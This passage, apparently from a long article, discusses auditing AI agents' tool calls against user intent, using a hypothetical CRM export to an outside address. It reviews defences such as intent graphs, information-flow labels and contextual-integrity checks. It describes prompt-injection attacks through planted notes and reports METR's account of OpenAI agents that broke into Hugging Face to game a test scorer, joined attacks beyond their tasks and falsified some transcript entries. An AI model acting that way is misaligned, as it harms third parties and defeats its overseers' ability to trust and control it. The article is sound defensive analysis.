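| Interaction Record | int-001 | none | Manager: "Summarise the notes on our EU customers" |
| Action Record | act-456 | int-001 | crm_export, all EU customers, outside address |

An investigator who starts from the export can follow the reference to the manager's message and see that the message doesn't mention an export. The reference shows only which conversation the action belonged to, so a person or program still has to compare the two records.

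The proposal is an individual draft from September 2026 with no official standing so far, and the field names in its examples are placeholders. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), another draft, is the leading candidate for the format for recording conversations between users and agents. Its first version was published in February and was due to expire on 29 August. IETF drafts last at most six months unless somebody updates them, so a company that builds on either draft should expect changes.

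Kasselman and colleagues use "mission" to mean the task or objective an agent will pursue, usually written in ordinary language. Before requesting access, the agent (or whoever plans for it) works out which resources the mission requires. "Count our EU customers" might require permission to read one table, while the permissions for "send the list to the mailing firm" would have to include an export.

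The draft leaves open how to get from the mission to the permissions, which is the hard part. It also sets out the minimum that an audit log must contain:

- the agent's identity, and the user or system it acted for, if any
- the tool or resource, the requested action and whether the system allowed it
- the time, and an identifier for linking related records
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
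- any later withdrawal of access, with the cause

The list doesn't include the mission, so a company could meet every requirement for the export call without recording what the manager had asked for. This is an odd gap in a draft meant to give agents access "for the right reason", although a company could add a field for the mission.

MCP has no accepted field for purpose either. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* describes enhancement proposals as the main way to propose major changes to the protocol. A proposal is "accepted" while it awaits a reference implementation, a working example of the feature, and "final" once that example is complete. The Model Context Protocol list of accepted and final proposals covers subjects from tool names to trace identifiers, but no title on it mentions intent or purpose. The list leaves out proposals that are still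 under discussion.

Some software already records intent without a standard. PostHog's *Capturing agent intent* documents one example, made for developers who want to know how agents use their MCP servers. The code adds an argument called "context" to each compatible tool. The argument's description is an instruction to explain, in 15 to 25 words, why the agent is calling the tool and how the call supports the user's goal. The agent fills in the argument, PostHog stores the text as the call's intent, and the code removes the argument before the tool runs. One sample reads "Retrieving a customer's recent pageviews to triage a drop in conversion".

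That is a stated reason, despite the field's name. The agent can also leave it out, and the call will still go through. The developer can then supply a function that makes up an explanation, which PostHog marks as "inferred". The simplest such function builds a sentence from the tool's name. For the export call, it would produce "Invoking crm_export", which only adds a verb to the bare record. Anyone using these entries in an investigation should read the source label before the text.

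A third source of evidence is a value called userIntent under the key io.modelcontextprotocol/aiInvocation, which PostHog's Rust SDK checks first. The core specification doesn't define this field, so developers can't count on clients to send it, though the key looks official because its prefix is reserved for the protocol itself. The field may still catch on, as the trace keys did before the Model Context Protocol project made them official.

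Even an official field would have to make clear whose words it held. A client could copy the user's request into userIntent, or the model could summarize it. If the agent has already read a note planted by an attacker, that summary may include what the attacker wants. Two separate fields would be safer, one for the user's words, copied by the host, and one for the agent's explanation.

### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

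Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, often called a chain of thought, can be much longer and messier than a stated reason written for a log. Designers of audit systems disagree about whether to keep it, though it would give investigators more evidence.

Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning. They argue that it makes a poor permanent record because it varies between providers and between versions of the same model. It also raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and some providers may forbid customers by contract to log it. They instead record the sources an agent retrieved, with a hash of each. This can help an investigator find a planted instruction by showing that the agent read a certain note before the export and confirming that the note hasn't changed since.

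Vispute and Kadam take the other side, although they want short, structured entries rather than the raw text. Their main argument is that an agent can make the same call for different reasons. In one run, it checks the database's listener because it is working through the system layer by layer. In another, it checks the listener because an error message contained the letters TNS, which pointed there. The calls and results are the same, so nobody could recover the reason from them later. The model's replies might contain the reason, but Vispute and Kadam consider extracting it afterwards too unreliable for comparing large numbers of runs.

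They acknowledge that these entries can be unreliable, because an agent may invent an explanation after the fact or fill in the fields with plausible but meaningless words. Explanations also vary in style between models, and a prompt that asks for more reasoning may only produce more text. They compare the entries to a doctor's case notes, which are also self-reported and which hospitals still rely on. The comparison is a little generous, because a doctor remembers the patient and can lose a licence over false notes, while a model questioned about an old call can only compose a new explanation from whatever text it is given.

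An agent's stated reasons can be partly tested. Vispute and Kadam suggest checking whether agents that report ruling out a DNS problem (a fault in the system that turns names into network addresses) actually run any DNS checks. Like the reconciler, this test can miss some cases, because an injected agent can state a reason that fits the call. If a reason matches an action, that is therefore only weak evidence that the reason was the real one. Vispute and Kadam don't report how often stated reasons are false.

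The objection about changing styles matters most to someone comparing thousands of runs, and much less after a serious incident, when investigators will be willing to read messy text. Privacy is the harder problem, because prompts and reasoning can be full of customers' details. Kühlewind and Birkholz want companies to be able to put only a hash of a conversation in a shared register and store the text elsewhere under their own control. A company could do the same with reasoning where its provider allows it, keeping the text for a few weeks and letting very few people open it. It would still need the user's actual words, because reasoning can't replace them.

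### What investigators read after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, when they were supposed to be doing hacking exercises in a test called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an unusually detailed attempt to find out what agents were trying to achieve. Two staff members from METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of single agents' runs, each with the agent's actions and raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

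METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score. They also believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, though METR understands that OpenAI never implemented such a check. A list of the agents' commands would have shown many attempts to get around this check, which an investigator would have struggled to explain without the agents' reasoning.

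The case also shows how the meanings of intent differ. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill on targets it had chosen, and each agent had its own exercise. The agents planned to pass by other means. METR found agents that recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway, so they hadn't just misunderstood what they were allowed to do. Some of the aims came from other agents. In 9 of 30 runs that METR sampled at random, the agent had received work that traced back to one agent that was handing out assignments. Someone reading only one of those nine transcripts could have missed where its plan came from.

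This is encouraging for people who want to retain agents' reasoning, because the agents wrote down things that counted against them. But investigators can find only the aims that an agent put into words, so the case can't show how often an agent's real aim is missing from its reasoning. METR's evidence had other limits. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and there was so much text that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI limited direct quotation of raw reasoning to thirty excerpts to protect its intellectual property, so readers see some of the rest only in paraphrase.

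According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations of such incidents to establish how an agent's reasoning changed over time and whether it tried to deceive people. Few companies have the records to do that. METR worked from full transcripts and the agents' own messages rather than MCP logs. An MCP log of the same runs would have included any calls the agents made through MCP servers but, by default, none of their reasoning.

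## Checking a call against what the user asked for

If the host kept the manager's message, a person can compare it with the export record to see whether it mentions an export. Nobody can do that by hand for thousands of calls a day, so several research groups have built programs to make the comparison. Because a call is a tool name with some arguments, something first has to translate the user's sentence into conditions that a call can meet or break.

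Shavit checks calls against the user's request with an intent graph, a plan of the steps the task should need. A language model writes the graph once, before the agent starts work, and ordinary code then checks every call against it. The model's input includes the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and the list of available tools, but nothing the agent reads later. A planted note may lead the agent to try to export the customer list, but it can't add that step to the plan, because the plan was written before the agent opened the note.

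### From a request to a graph

Formally, an intent graph is a tuple G = (V, E, Λ, Π, R). The table illustrates each letter with the AgentDojo task from the first section, about the guests at a networking event on 26 May. Shavit reports that the plan for this task contained only calendar and contact lookups. The finer details in the table are invented.

| Part | Meaning | For the networking event |
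|---|---|---|
| V | The goals, or steps of the plan | v1: find the event; v2: find the guests' addresses |
| E | The order; an edge u → v means that v can't start until u is done | v1 → v2 |
| Λ | The tools each goal permits | v1: calendar search; v2: contact search |
| Π | For each goal, a condition on the call's arguments that is either true or false | v1: the date is 26 May; v2: none |
| R | Whether a goal may be repeated | Both may |

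Each condition is a one-line expression in the programming language Python. The one for v1 might be:

```
"05-26" in params.get("date", "")
```

This expression is true if the call's date argument contains "05-26". The audit allows only a short list of harmless operations in these expressions, because a language model wrote them and the audit runs them. Shavit still advises against relying on restricted Python in a real deployment.

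The model that writes the graph follows three rules. It lists only tools that the request plausibly needs. It adds an edge only if one step needs another's result or the user specified an order. It restricts an argument only when the request fixes the value, so it sets a condition on the event's date but not on the guests' names, which the agent has yet to look up. As a result, 61% of the goals in the experiments left the arguments unrestricted, so any call to a permitted tool would satisfy them.

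### The audit, one call at a time

When the agent makes a call, the audit takes these steps:

1. Find the open goals, meaning those whose preceding goals are all done.
2. Keep the open goals that permit the call's tool. If there are none, block the call. The reason is "unknown" if the tool appears nowhere in the graph and "out of order" if it belongs to a goal that isn't open yet.
3. Test the arguments against the conditions of the goals that are left. If every condition fails, flag the call.
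4. Work out which further goals the call would open. If they involve serious administrative powers, block the call.
5. Compare the call's text arguments with those of any call that failed steps 2 to 4 in the last 30 seconds. If they overlap, flag the call, but still mark its goal as done.
6. Otherwise, allow the call and mark its goal as done.

A blocked call doesn't run, and a company can send a flagged call to a reviewer. The whole procedure takes a median of 5.7 microseconds per call, and writing the graph takes about 3.6 seconds per task.

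In the networking task, only v1 is open at the start. The agent searches the calendar for 26 May, and the call goes through because v1 permits that tool and the condition is true. That opens v2, so the contact search passes too. The event's description contains the planted instruction, and the agent obeys it by calling send_email. No goal permits send_email, so step 2 blocks the call as unknown. A language model can write a different plan each time, so Shavit generated three graphs for the task, and all three blocked the email.

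The audit doesn't check whether the email looks suspicious, so an attacker gains nothing by making the planted text more persuasive. It would also have blocked an email that the user would have been glad to see sent.

### Results on replayed attacks

Shavit tested the audit on logs from AgentDojo, whose 97 tasks cover banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. The logs contain one attack-free run of each task and 629 runs with a planted instruction. Shavit's code went through the recorded calls without running the agent, and counted an attack as stopped if the audit flagged or blocked its first malicious call. Shavit used 21 tasks for design decisions and took the main results from the other 76, on which the original agent had fallen for 45.7% of attacks.

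| Check | Attacks that succeed, judged at the first malicious call | Attacks that succeed, judged at the harmful step | Legitimate tasks flagged or blocked | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool list only | 10.2% | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool list and argument conditions | 5.5% | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Full audit | 3.3% | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
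| Tool list only, lookups exempt | 17.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Tool list and argument conditions, lookups exempt | 13.4% | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The full audit cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it also flagged 40% of legitimate tasks. Most of the protection came from the crudest part, the list of permitted tools, which alone cut the rate to 10.2%. Step 4 never caught a malicious call. The rules about order stopped only another 2.2% of attacks but nearly doubled the share of legitimate tasks blocked, because agents often do harmless things in a different order from the one the planner expected.

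In the last two rows, lookups are exempt from the checks. Of the 69 tools in AgentDojo, 44 only read the user's own data, and Shavit exempted these because a planted instruction to read something does no harm until the agent sends or changes something. An attack often begins with such a lookup, for example an email search, so measuring attack success at the first malicious call makes the exemption look worse than it is. The "harmful step" is the first malicious call that isn't an exempt lookup. Shavit introduced this measure after seeing the problem, which is a reason for some caution, but the table includes results for both measures. Web page fetches are still audited because a web address can carry data out. When Shavit exempted them too, attack success at the harmful step under the full audit rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

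Shavit prefers the variant in the last row, which stops all but 4.3% of attacks at the harmful step and blocks 8.8% of legitimate tasks. That is a fair choice for a company that wants to stop calls as they happen. A security team reading logs the next day should look at the flagged column instead, because somebody has to read every flag and this variant flags a quarter of legitimate tasks. The tool list with lookups exempt flags about a third as many legitimate tasks but lets through roughly twice as many attacks.

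These are shares of tasks. Counted by call, the false positive rate was 25.0% for the full audit and 9.7% for the preferred variant.

### Why legitimate calls fail the check

The plans permitted an average of 4.1 of the 11 to 28 tools available to the agent. They covered 91.5% of the calls in the attack-free runs, but covered every call in only 84.9% of those runs, and one missing tool is enough to get a task flagged. At least 15% of legitimate tasks therefore needed a tool that the plan had left out. Checking calls against the tool list alone flagged 16.2%, which is close to the minimum for these plans unless some tools are exempt.

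The planner works from the request alone, before anybody has looked at the calendar or the inbox. This provides the protection, but it also causes the omissions, because the planner must predict what the agent will need. Many of the missing steps were trivial, such as listing the Slack channels before reading one. Of the 73 legitimate calls that the full audit flagged in one set of graphs, 32 looked up the user's own data and 12 fetched web pages.

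Shavit sends the remaining flags to a second language model, the guardian, which decides whether the task requires each flagged call. The guardian's input is the request, the plan, the earlier calls and the reason for the flag. It doesn't include what the tools returned, so planted text can reach the guardian only if the agent has copied some into an argument. The guardian can also run small expressions, for example to check whether a recipient's name appears in the request.

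Under the full audit, the guardian released 23 of the 73 legitimate calls and one of 238 malicious ones. The malicious call was an email search that the user's own task could have required. Under the preferred variant, it released 7 of 28 legitimate calls and none of 226 malicious ones. The share of legitimate tasks flagged fell from 27.6% to 21.1%. The starting figure differs from the table because Shavit ran the guardian on only one of the three sets of graphs. This is a real improvement at 3.6 seconds per flagged call, but about a fifth of legitimate tasks are still flagged.

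These figures may overstate how many tasks would go unfinished, because a replay treats a blocked task as a failure, whereas a live agent can try another route. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that writes a policy for each task, and its evaluation ran live agents on the same 97 tasks. The agents completed one to five fewer tasks with the policies than without them, and at most two fewer with a plain list of permitted tools. Two tasks is about 2% of the total, compared with 16% in Shavit's replay, though the planners and agents were different.

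Planning ahead is also easy in AgentDojo. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, for instance because the agent has to fetch a one-time login code from the inbox. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of these without a defence. With a filter that picks the permitted tools in advance, it completed 8.3%, because the filter kept removing tools that only turned out to be necessary later. Li and colleagues had told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so a real deployment could do better, but probably not by enough to make up for such a large drop.

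Lists of approved recipients can block or flag legitimate calls even in simple tasks. In a small test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of approved payees cut completed banking tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) traces 15 of 16 false alarms on AgentDojo to users who had named the recipient only in ordinary prose, which the list of approved recipients did not cover. A manager who writes "send it to the mailing firm" and leaves the agent to find the address would set off the same kind of alarm.

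### Old attacks and current agents

Shavit works for Silverfort, a security vendor, and nobody else appears to have repeated the evaluation. The logs come from a 2024 model, and none of the attacks was designed to get around the audit. Replaying logs is otherwise a reasonable test for a team that judges calls afterwards, since that team also works from recorded calls. The replay overstates the protection for a company that wants to block calls live, because a hijacked agent might find another way to do what the attacker wants after a call is blocked.

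In the live pilot mentioned in the first section, GPT-5.2 read the planted text in all 20 runs and never obeyed it, so the audit had nothing to prevent and Shavit didn't run the defended version. Twenty runs are too few to show that the model is safe, because an agent that obeyed one planted instruction in ten would still get through 20 runs without a failure about 12% of the time.

Larger tests from 2026 confirm that the old attacks have mostly stopped working. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), attacks with a fixed goal succeeded on AgentDojo in 0.8% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% against Claude Opus 5. The rates rose to 13.7% and 3.4% when the planted goal was close to the user's task and would only make the result incorrect, and to 2.1% and 1.4% when the goal was close to the task but harmful.

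Attackers can also reword a planted text and try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that texts planted for web-browsing agents, in their original wording, worked on at most 4% of tasks. After up to 64 attempts with revised wording, they worked on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of seven models, and on 95% against the least resistant. The Sonnet 5 figure was 7.9% for attacks that had to change something rather than just distort an answer.

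A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026), none of 140 multi-step browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded, but attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100% of the time in a coding test. A company therefore can't infer from a good browser score that its sales agent will ignore a planted customer note.

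The attacks that still work are hard for an intent graph to catch. A planted goal close to the user's task can probably be achieved with the same tools, which the plan already permits. Vague requests, such as "Please sort out the spring mailing", also make the agent easier to attack. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash in banking tasks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had fully specified the task and 66.7% when the user had left the most to the agent. Vague requests make the check harder too, because the planner has to permit more tools or block more legitimate work.

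### Other ways to make the comparison

A plan can also grow during the run. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules about tools and arguments from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules permit only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes permitting the tools needed for that. A solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules permits anything that another doesn't, identifies this as an expansion, which needs approval. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model is fooled into proposing a rule that permits this, the change is another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

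In live AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every expansion approved automatically. Attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed the rules, and only 6% of changes needed approval. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports an outside rerun of Progent with handwritten rules in which no attack succeeded. On the less predictable tasks from Li and colleagues, however, GPT-4o with Progent completed only 6.7%. Longer tasks with more tools gave the model more chances to write a rule that was too strict, and the mistakes accumulated.

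A company can instead start from its own written policy. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles such policies into checks on calls. With an agent based on the model Gemma, these checks reduced attack success in AgentDojo's banking tasks from 46.5% to zero. But planted instructions still diverted some payments to payees the user already knew, and in nine office runs with another model, Llama, the agent deleted things on an attacker's orders. AgentDojo's scoring didn't count these as successful attacks, so other low scores on AgentDojo could leave out similar cases.

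A second model can also review the agent's behaviour without a plan. Designers disagree about what the reviewer should see. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives it the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so that it can detect when the agent drifts from the user's goal. On replayed AgentDojo logs from ten models, this cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the task completion rate also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%.

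Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the opposite choice. The reviewer in this coding tool sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the tools' output. Anthropic worries that an agent could talk the reviewer into approving a bad call, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed to it. A quick filter checks each call that the coding tool's standing rules haven't already allowed, and a slower second stage reconsiders the calls the filter flags. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage reduced the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%.

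That is far lower than Shavit's 9.7%, though the comparison is loose because coding involves many routine calls. The trade-off was that the two stages together let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but took something the user had said to authorise more than it did. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic published these figures about its own product, and it is confident enough in the method to now apply it by default on most of its paid plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

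Anthropic also tried a version of the reviewer that saw only the calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for this version, but the result is unusually direct evidence that seeing the user's request helps a reviewer tell which suspicious calls to allow.

A dependency graph shows how the steps of a task feed into one another. *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plans this graph before the run, as Shavit does, but lets the agent add lookups along the way while refusing any new step that would change something. It also handles planted instructions that need the same tool as the user's task. If the user wants to pay a bill and a planted text demands a transfer to somebody else, the system returns a fake confirmation of the transfer without making it. The agent then treats the planted instruction as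 finished and fills in the bill payment correctly. Shavit's closest imitation of a planned dependency graph, the tool list with ordering rules, let 8.1% of attacks through and flagged 28.5% of legitimate tasks, but it lacked both refinements.

*AgentArmor* (2025) builds its graph from the run itself. It puts the recorded steps in order, infers which earlier steps and data each one depended on, and adds known facts about the tools. It then applies security rules to the finished graph. The method suits an investigator with a complete log, because the graph can show that a note influenced the export even when the user's request was too vague to rule the export out. The method needs the tools' outputs, which many logs omit.

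### The export call under this check

A security team could apply Shavit's audit to the export call the next morning. The team would give the planner the saved request and the list of tools, but nothing the agent had read. For a scheduled job, the job's instruction would replace the request.

| Explanation | Request | Likely plan | Verdict on crm_export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | "Export all EU customers and send the list to the mailing firm" | crm_export for EU customers | Allowed |
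| Injected | "Summarise the notes on our EU customers" | Read the customer notes | Blocked as unknown |
| Overreach | "How many EU customers do we have?" | Count customers, if the CRM has a tool for that | Blocked as unknown; perhaps allowed if exporting is the only way to count |
| Impostor | "Export all EU customers and send the list to the mailing firm" | crm_export for EU customers | Allowed |

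The injected export is easy to catch, since summarising notes doesn't require an export. Catching the overreaching one depends on the CRM. If the only way to count customers is to export them, the planner has to permit crm_export, and because the request doesn't mention an upload address, the planner will probably leave that argument unrestricted. The agent can then send the whole list to an outsider without breaking the plan. Companies that want this check to work should give their agents narrow tools, such as one that returns only a count.

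The requested export passes, but that doesn't confirm that the list went to the right place. The manager named the mailing firm but not its address, so under Shavit's rules the plan accepts any address. If the agent had read a planted note giving a false new address for the firm, an export sent there would also have passed. To catch that, an investigator needs to know where the agent got the address.

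The impostor passes the audit because the audit treats every request as the real user's. The impostor typed a clear request under the manager's account, so the planner writes a plan that permits exactly what the impostor wants. When Shavit simulated one person taking over another's session, the audit detected the takeover no better than chance. Shavit suggests basing the graph on the user's standing role instead of the current request, but hasn't tested the idea. If the manager's role didn't include bulk exports, such a graph would flag the impostor's export, but also any that the manager really wanted.

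## What data the call touched and where the data went

The manager's message can show that somebody asked for an export, but not which data was in the file or who received it. The record of the export call contains a tool name, "all EU customers" and an address. The tool's author chose which fields an export includes, and the number of customers in it depended on what was in the CRM that night. The arguments don't include the fields or the number of customers, so the same call could have copied a nearly empty test system or data on all the company's EU customers.

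A tool's name doesn't reliably show what it does. "crm_export" also uploads the file, though its name suggests that it only reads data. A tool called "sync" might read, overwrite or delete records. A company that wants to exempt lookups from its checks, as Shavit does, has to sort its tools by what they actually do.

### Five facts to add

| Fact | Where to find it | For the export call |
|---|---|---|
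| Sensitivity of the records | The CRM's list of fields; the company's data policy | Contact details and account balances |
| Number of records | The CRM's log; the server's summary of the result | 2,400 customers |
| Effect: read, change or send outward | The tool's code or documentation | Reads and sends outward in one call |
| Destination and its owner | The list of suppliers; the registration of the web address | Outside the company; owner not yet known |
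| Provenance of each argument, meaning where its value came from | The conversation and tool results in the host | Address not yet traced |

The file held the balances and contact details of 2,400 customers. These contents don't help to choose between the four explanations, because the file would be the same in each, but they make the case more urgent. A thief with the file would know what each customer owes and could send them convincing demands for payment.

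The balances also complicate the innocent explanation. A mailing firm needs names and addresses, but it has no use for balances unless the letters are about unpaid bills. The manager may have asked for the export, and the address may be the right one, and the company may still have sent out data that it should have kept. (The record needs only the count and the type of data, since a log full of balances would be a second place to steal them from.)

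The volume of data an agent sends out is hard to judge one call at a time. An agent that exports 100 customers in each of 24 calls sends out as many as one that exports 2,400 at once, but a limit of 500 per call would stop only the single large export. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and named "aggregation bounds" as one of two main open gaps.

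### Contextual integrity

Even if the balances are sensitive, sending them may have been appropriate. The company's accountants may receive the same figures every quarter without objection. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the flow of information, not on the information alone. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but not when requesting product support.

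Five parameters describe a flow, as Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, set them out:

| Parameter | Meaning | Export call |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who passes the information on | The company, through agent-sales-01 |
| Recipient | Who gets it | Whoever controls the upload address |
| Subject | Whom it is about | 2,400 EU customers |
| Type of information | What it reveals | Contact details and balances |
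| Transmission principle | The condition under which it may pass | For the mailing firm, a contract to use the list only for the company's letters |

According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a flow is appropriate only when all five parameters fit the norms of the context.

The requested export passes on the recipient but probably fails on the type of information, because it includes the balances. The injected export fails on the recipient and on the transmission principle, because no contract allows the attacker to receive any data. An address left over from an earlier task might belong to a genuine supplier whose contract covers something else. The impostor's call passed the check against the user's request, but it fails this one if the address belongs to a stranger. If the impostor used a popular file-sharing service, the team will learn only the name of the service.

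Someone has to supply the norms. According to *Privacy Conductor*, researchers have taken them from legislation or from surveys that ask people to judge short scenarios. A company can start with its supplier contracts and what it told customers when it collected their data. These won't cover every case, and reasonable people may disagree about whether, for example, a mailing firm should know who is behind on payments.

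### How often agents overshare

Several groups have used the theory to test agents. Fu and colleagues simulated office tasks in which an agent had to write a message using a mixture of necessary and sensitive material. The nine models tested leaked at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least often, but it also left out almost half of the necessary material, so its low rate partly reflects poor performance on the task. Messages to outsiders generally leaked less than messages within the company, which is mildly reassuring about data sent outside.

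*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 936 tasks in 11 applications, which the agents reached through MCP tools. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a candidate, and an agent built on GPT-6 Astra also sent the hiring manager the candidate's background check. The share of tasks with leaks ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. These rates overstate the problem in ordinary work because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing.

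The agents leaked credit-card information in 17.1% of cases on average, booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. They seem better at recognising data that looks secret than other data the recipient has no reason to see. Neither test involved an attacker. An unnecessary field in an export, such as the balances in this file, is therefore weak evidence on its own of an attack such as a planted note.

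Dong and colleagues had agents prepare a product offer and let them see the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. To add pressure, a memo in the task materials claimed that the tool call required these details. Depending on the model, the agent copied protected details into the arguments in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions, counting those with the weakest privacy policy. In the 90 sessions with an explicit restriction, the agents broke it 40 times. The test was limited to 120 calls, the customers were invented, and no data left the researchers' machine. It still shows why an agent that is allowed to see data shouldn't be assumed to have permission to send it.

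A company can have ordinary code, rather than the agent, decide whether data may be sent. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) registers each sensitive record in advance with its owner, its category and the people who may receive it. Before any outbound call runs, the code extracts the destination and the content and compares them with the register. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model reviews the records and the proposed message before anything is sent. With such a register, the question of who owned the address in the export call would have come up at 02:14 instead of the next morning.

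### Following data through a run

Information-flow control can show where the agent got the address, which none of these checks does. It labels data and carries the labels over to everything a program or model derives from that data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft.

A FIDES label can have two parts. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is trusted only if both were, and

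readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carl may read x, and Bob, Carl and Dana may read y, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both. FIDES checks two rules before a call:

1. A call with consequences may run only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice of tool or the arguments.
2. An argument may go out through a channel only if R ⊆ S, where R is everyone who can read the channel and S is everyone who may read the argument.

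In the simplest version, everything the model reads goes into one context with one label. For the injected export, the label would change like this:

| Step | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for a summary of customer notes | Trusted | Anyone |
| The agent reads the notes, which include text from outsiders | Untrusted | Sales department |
| The agent proposes crm_export with the outside address | Untrusted, so rule 1 stops the call | Sales department, so rule 2 stops it too |

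Rule 2 misses confidential data that a tool fetches and uploads by itself, because that data never becomes an argument. In the requested case, the agent might read nothing before the export, and the only arguments would be "EU" and an address from the manager's message. Neither is confidential, so the call would pass even though the tool uploads customers' balances. A company that wants the rule to cover the balances should split the tool in two, so that one tool fetches the customers and another uploads a file whose contents have a label.

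The simple version is also very restrictive, since an agent that has read one untrusted note can't do anything of consequence afterwards. FIDES avoids some of this by hiding untrusted results. Suppose a user wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague:

1. The agent calls read_emails. FIDES stores the emails in a variable, and the model that plans the task sees only the variable's name.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary into another variable.
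3. The agent calls send_message with the colleague's name from the user's request and the variable that holds the summary.

A planted instruction in an email can still corrupt the summary, but it can't change the recipient, because the planning model never reads it. Each argument also keeps its own label, so a rule can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message. Such a rule would catch the false address for the mailing firm that the intent graph allowed, but not an address typed by the impostor, because FIDES trusts the user's messages by default.

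Labels can also outlast a single task. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe an agent that fetches an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If an attacker has changed the account number, the agent can carry out the right steps and still pay the wrong person. Their system stores the invoice with its label, so the account number is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday.

### What labels cost

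Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Set-up | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Label checks, one shared context | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, the researchers counted no truly successful attacks, compared with 152 against the unprotected agent. But the agent failed at about half of the banking tasks. Many of these ask it to read a file and follow the instructions inside, which the rules forbid. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

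Girrens and Wang report a worse tradeoff between security and task completion. Their agent plans every step before it reads anything, which alone held attack success to 0.4%. Adding labels cut attack success to zero, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The attacks were of a well-known type, so the labels might have shown more benefit against stronger ones.

When a team reads logs afterwards, a strict label takes up a reviewer's time instead of making a task fail. It could take up a lot, since the label check in *SPA* stopped about 53% of runs. A team would do better to leave labels out of its alarms and check them only after something else has raised suspicion. At that point, "the address came from a customer note" is about the most useful thing a record of the export could contain.

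### Ordinary calls that are dangerous together

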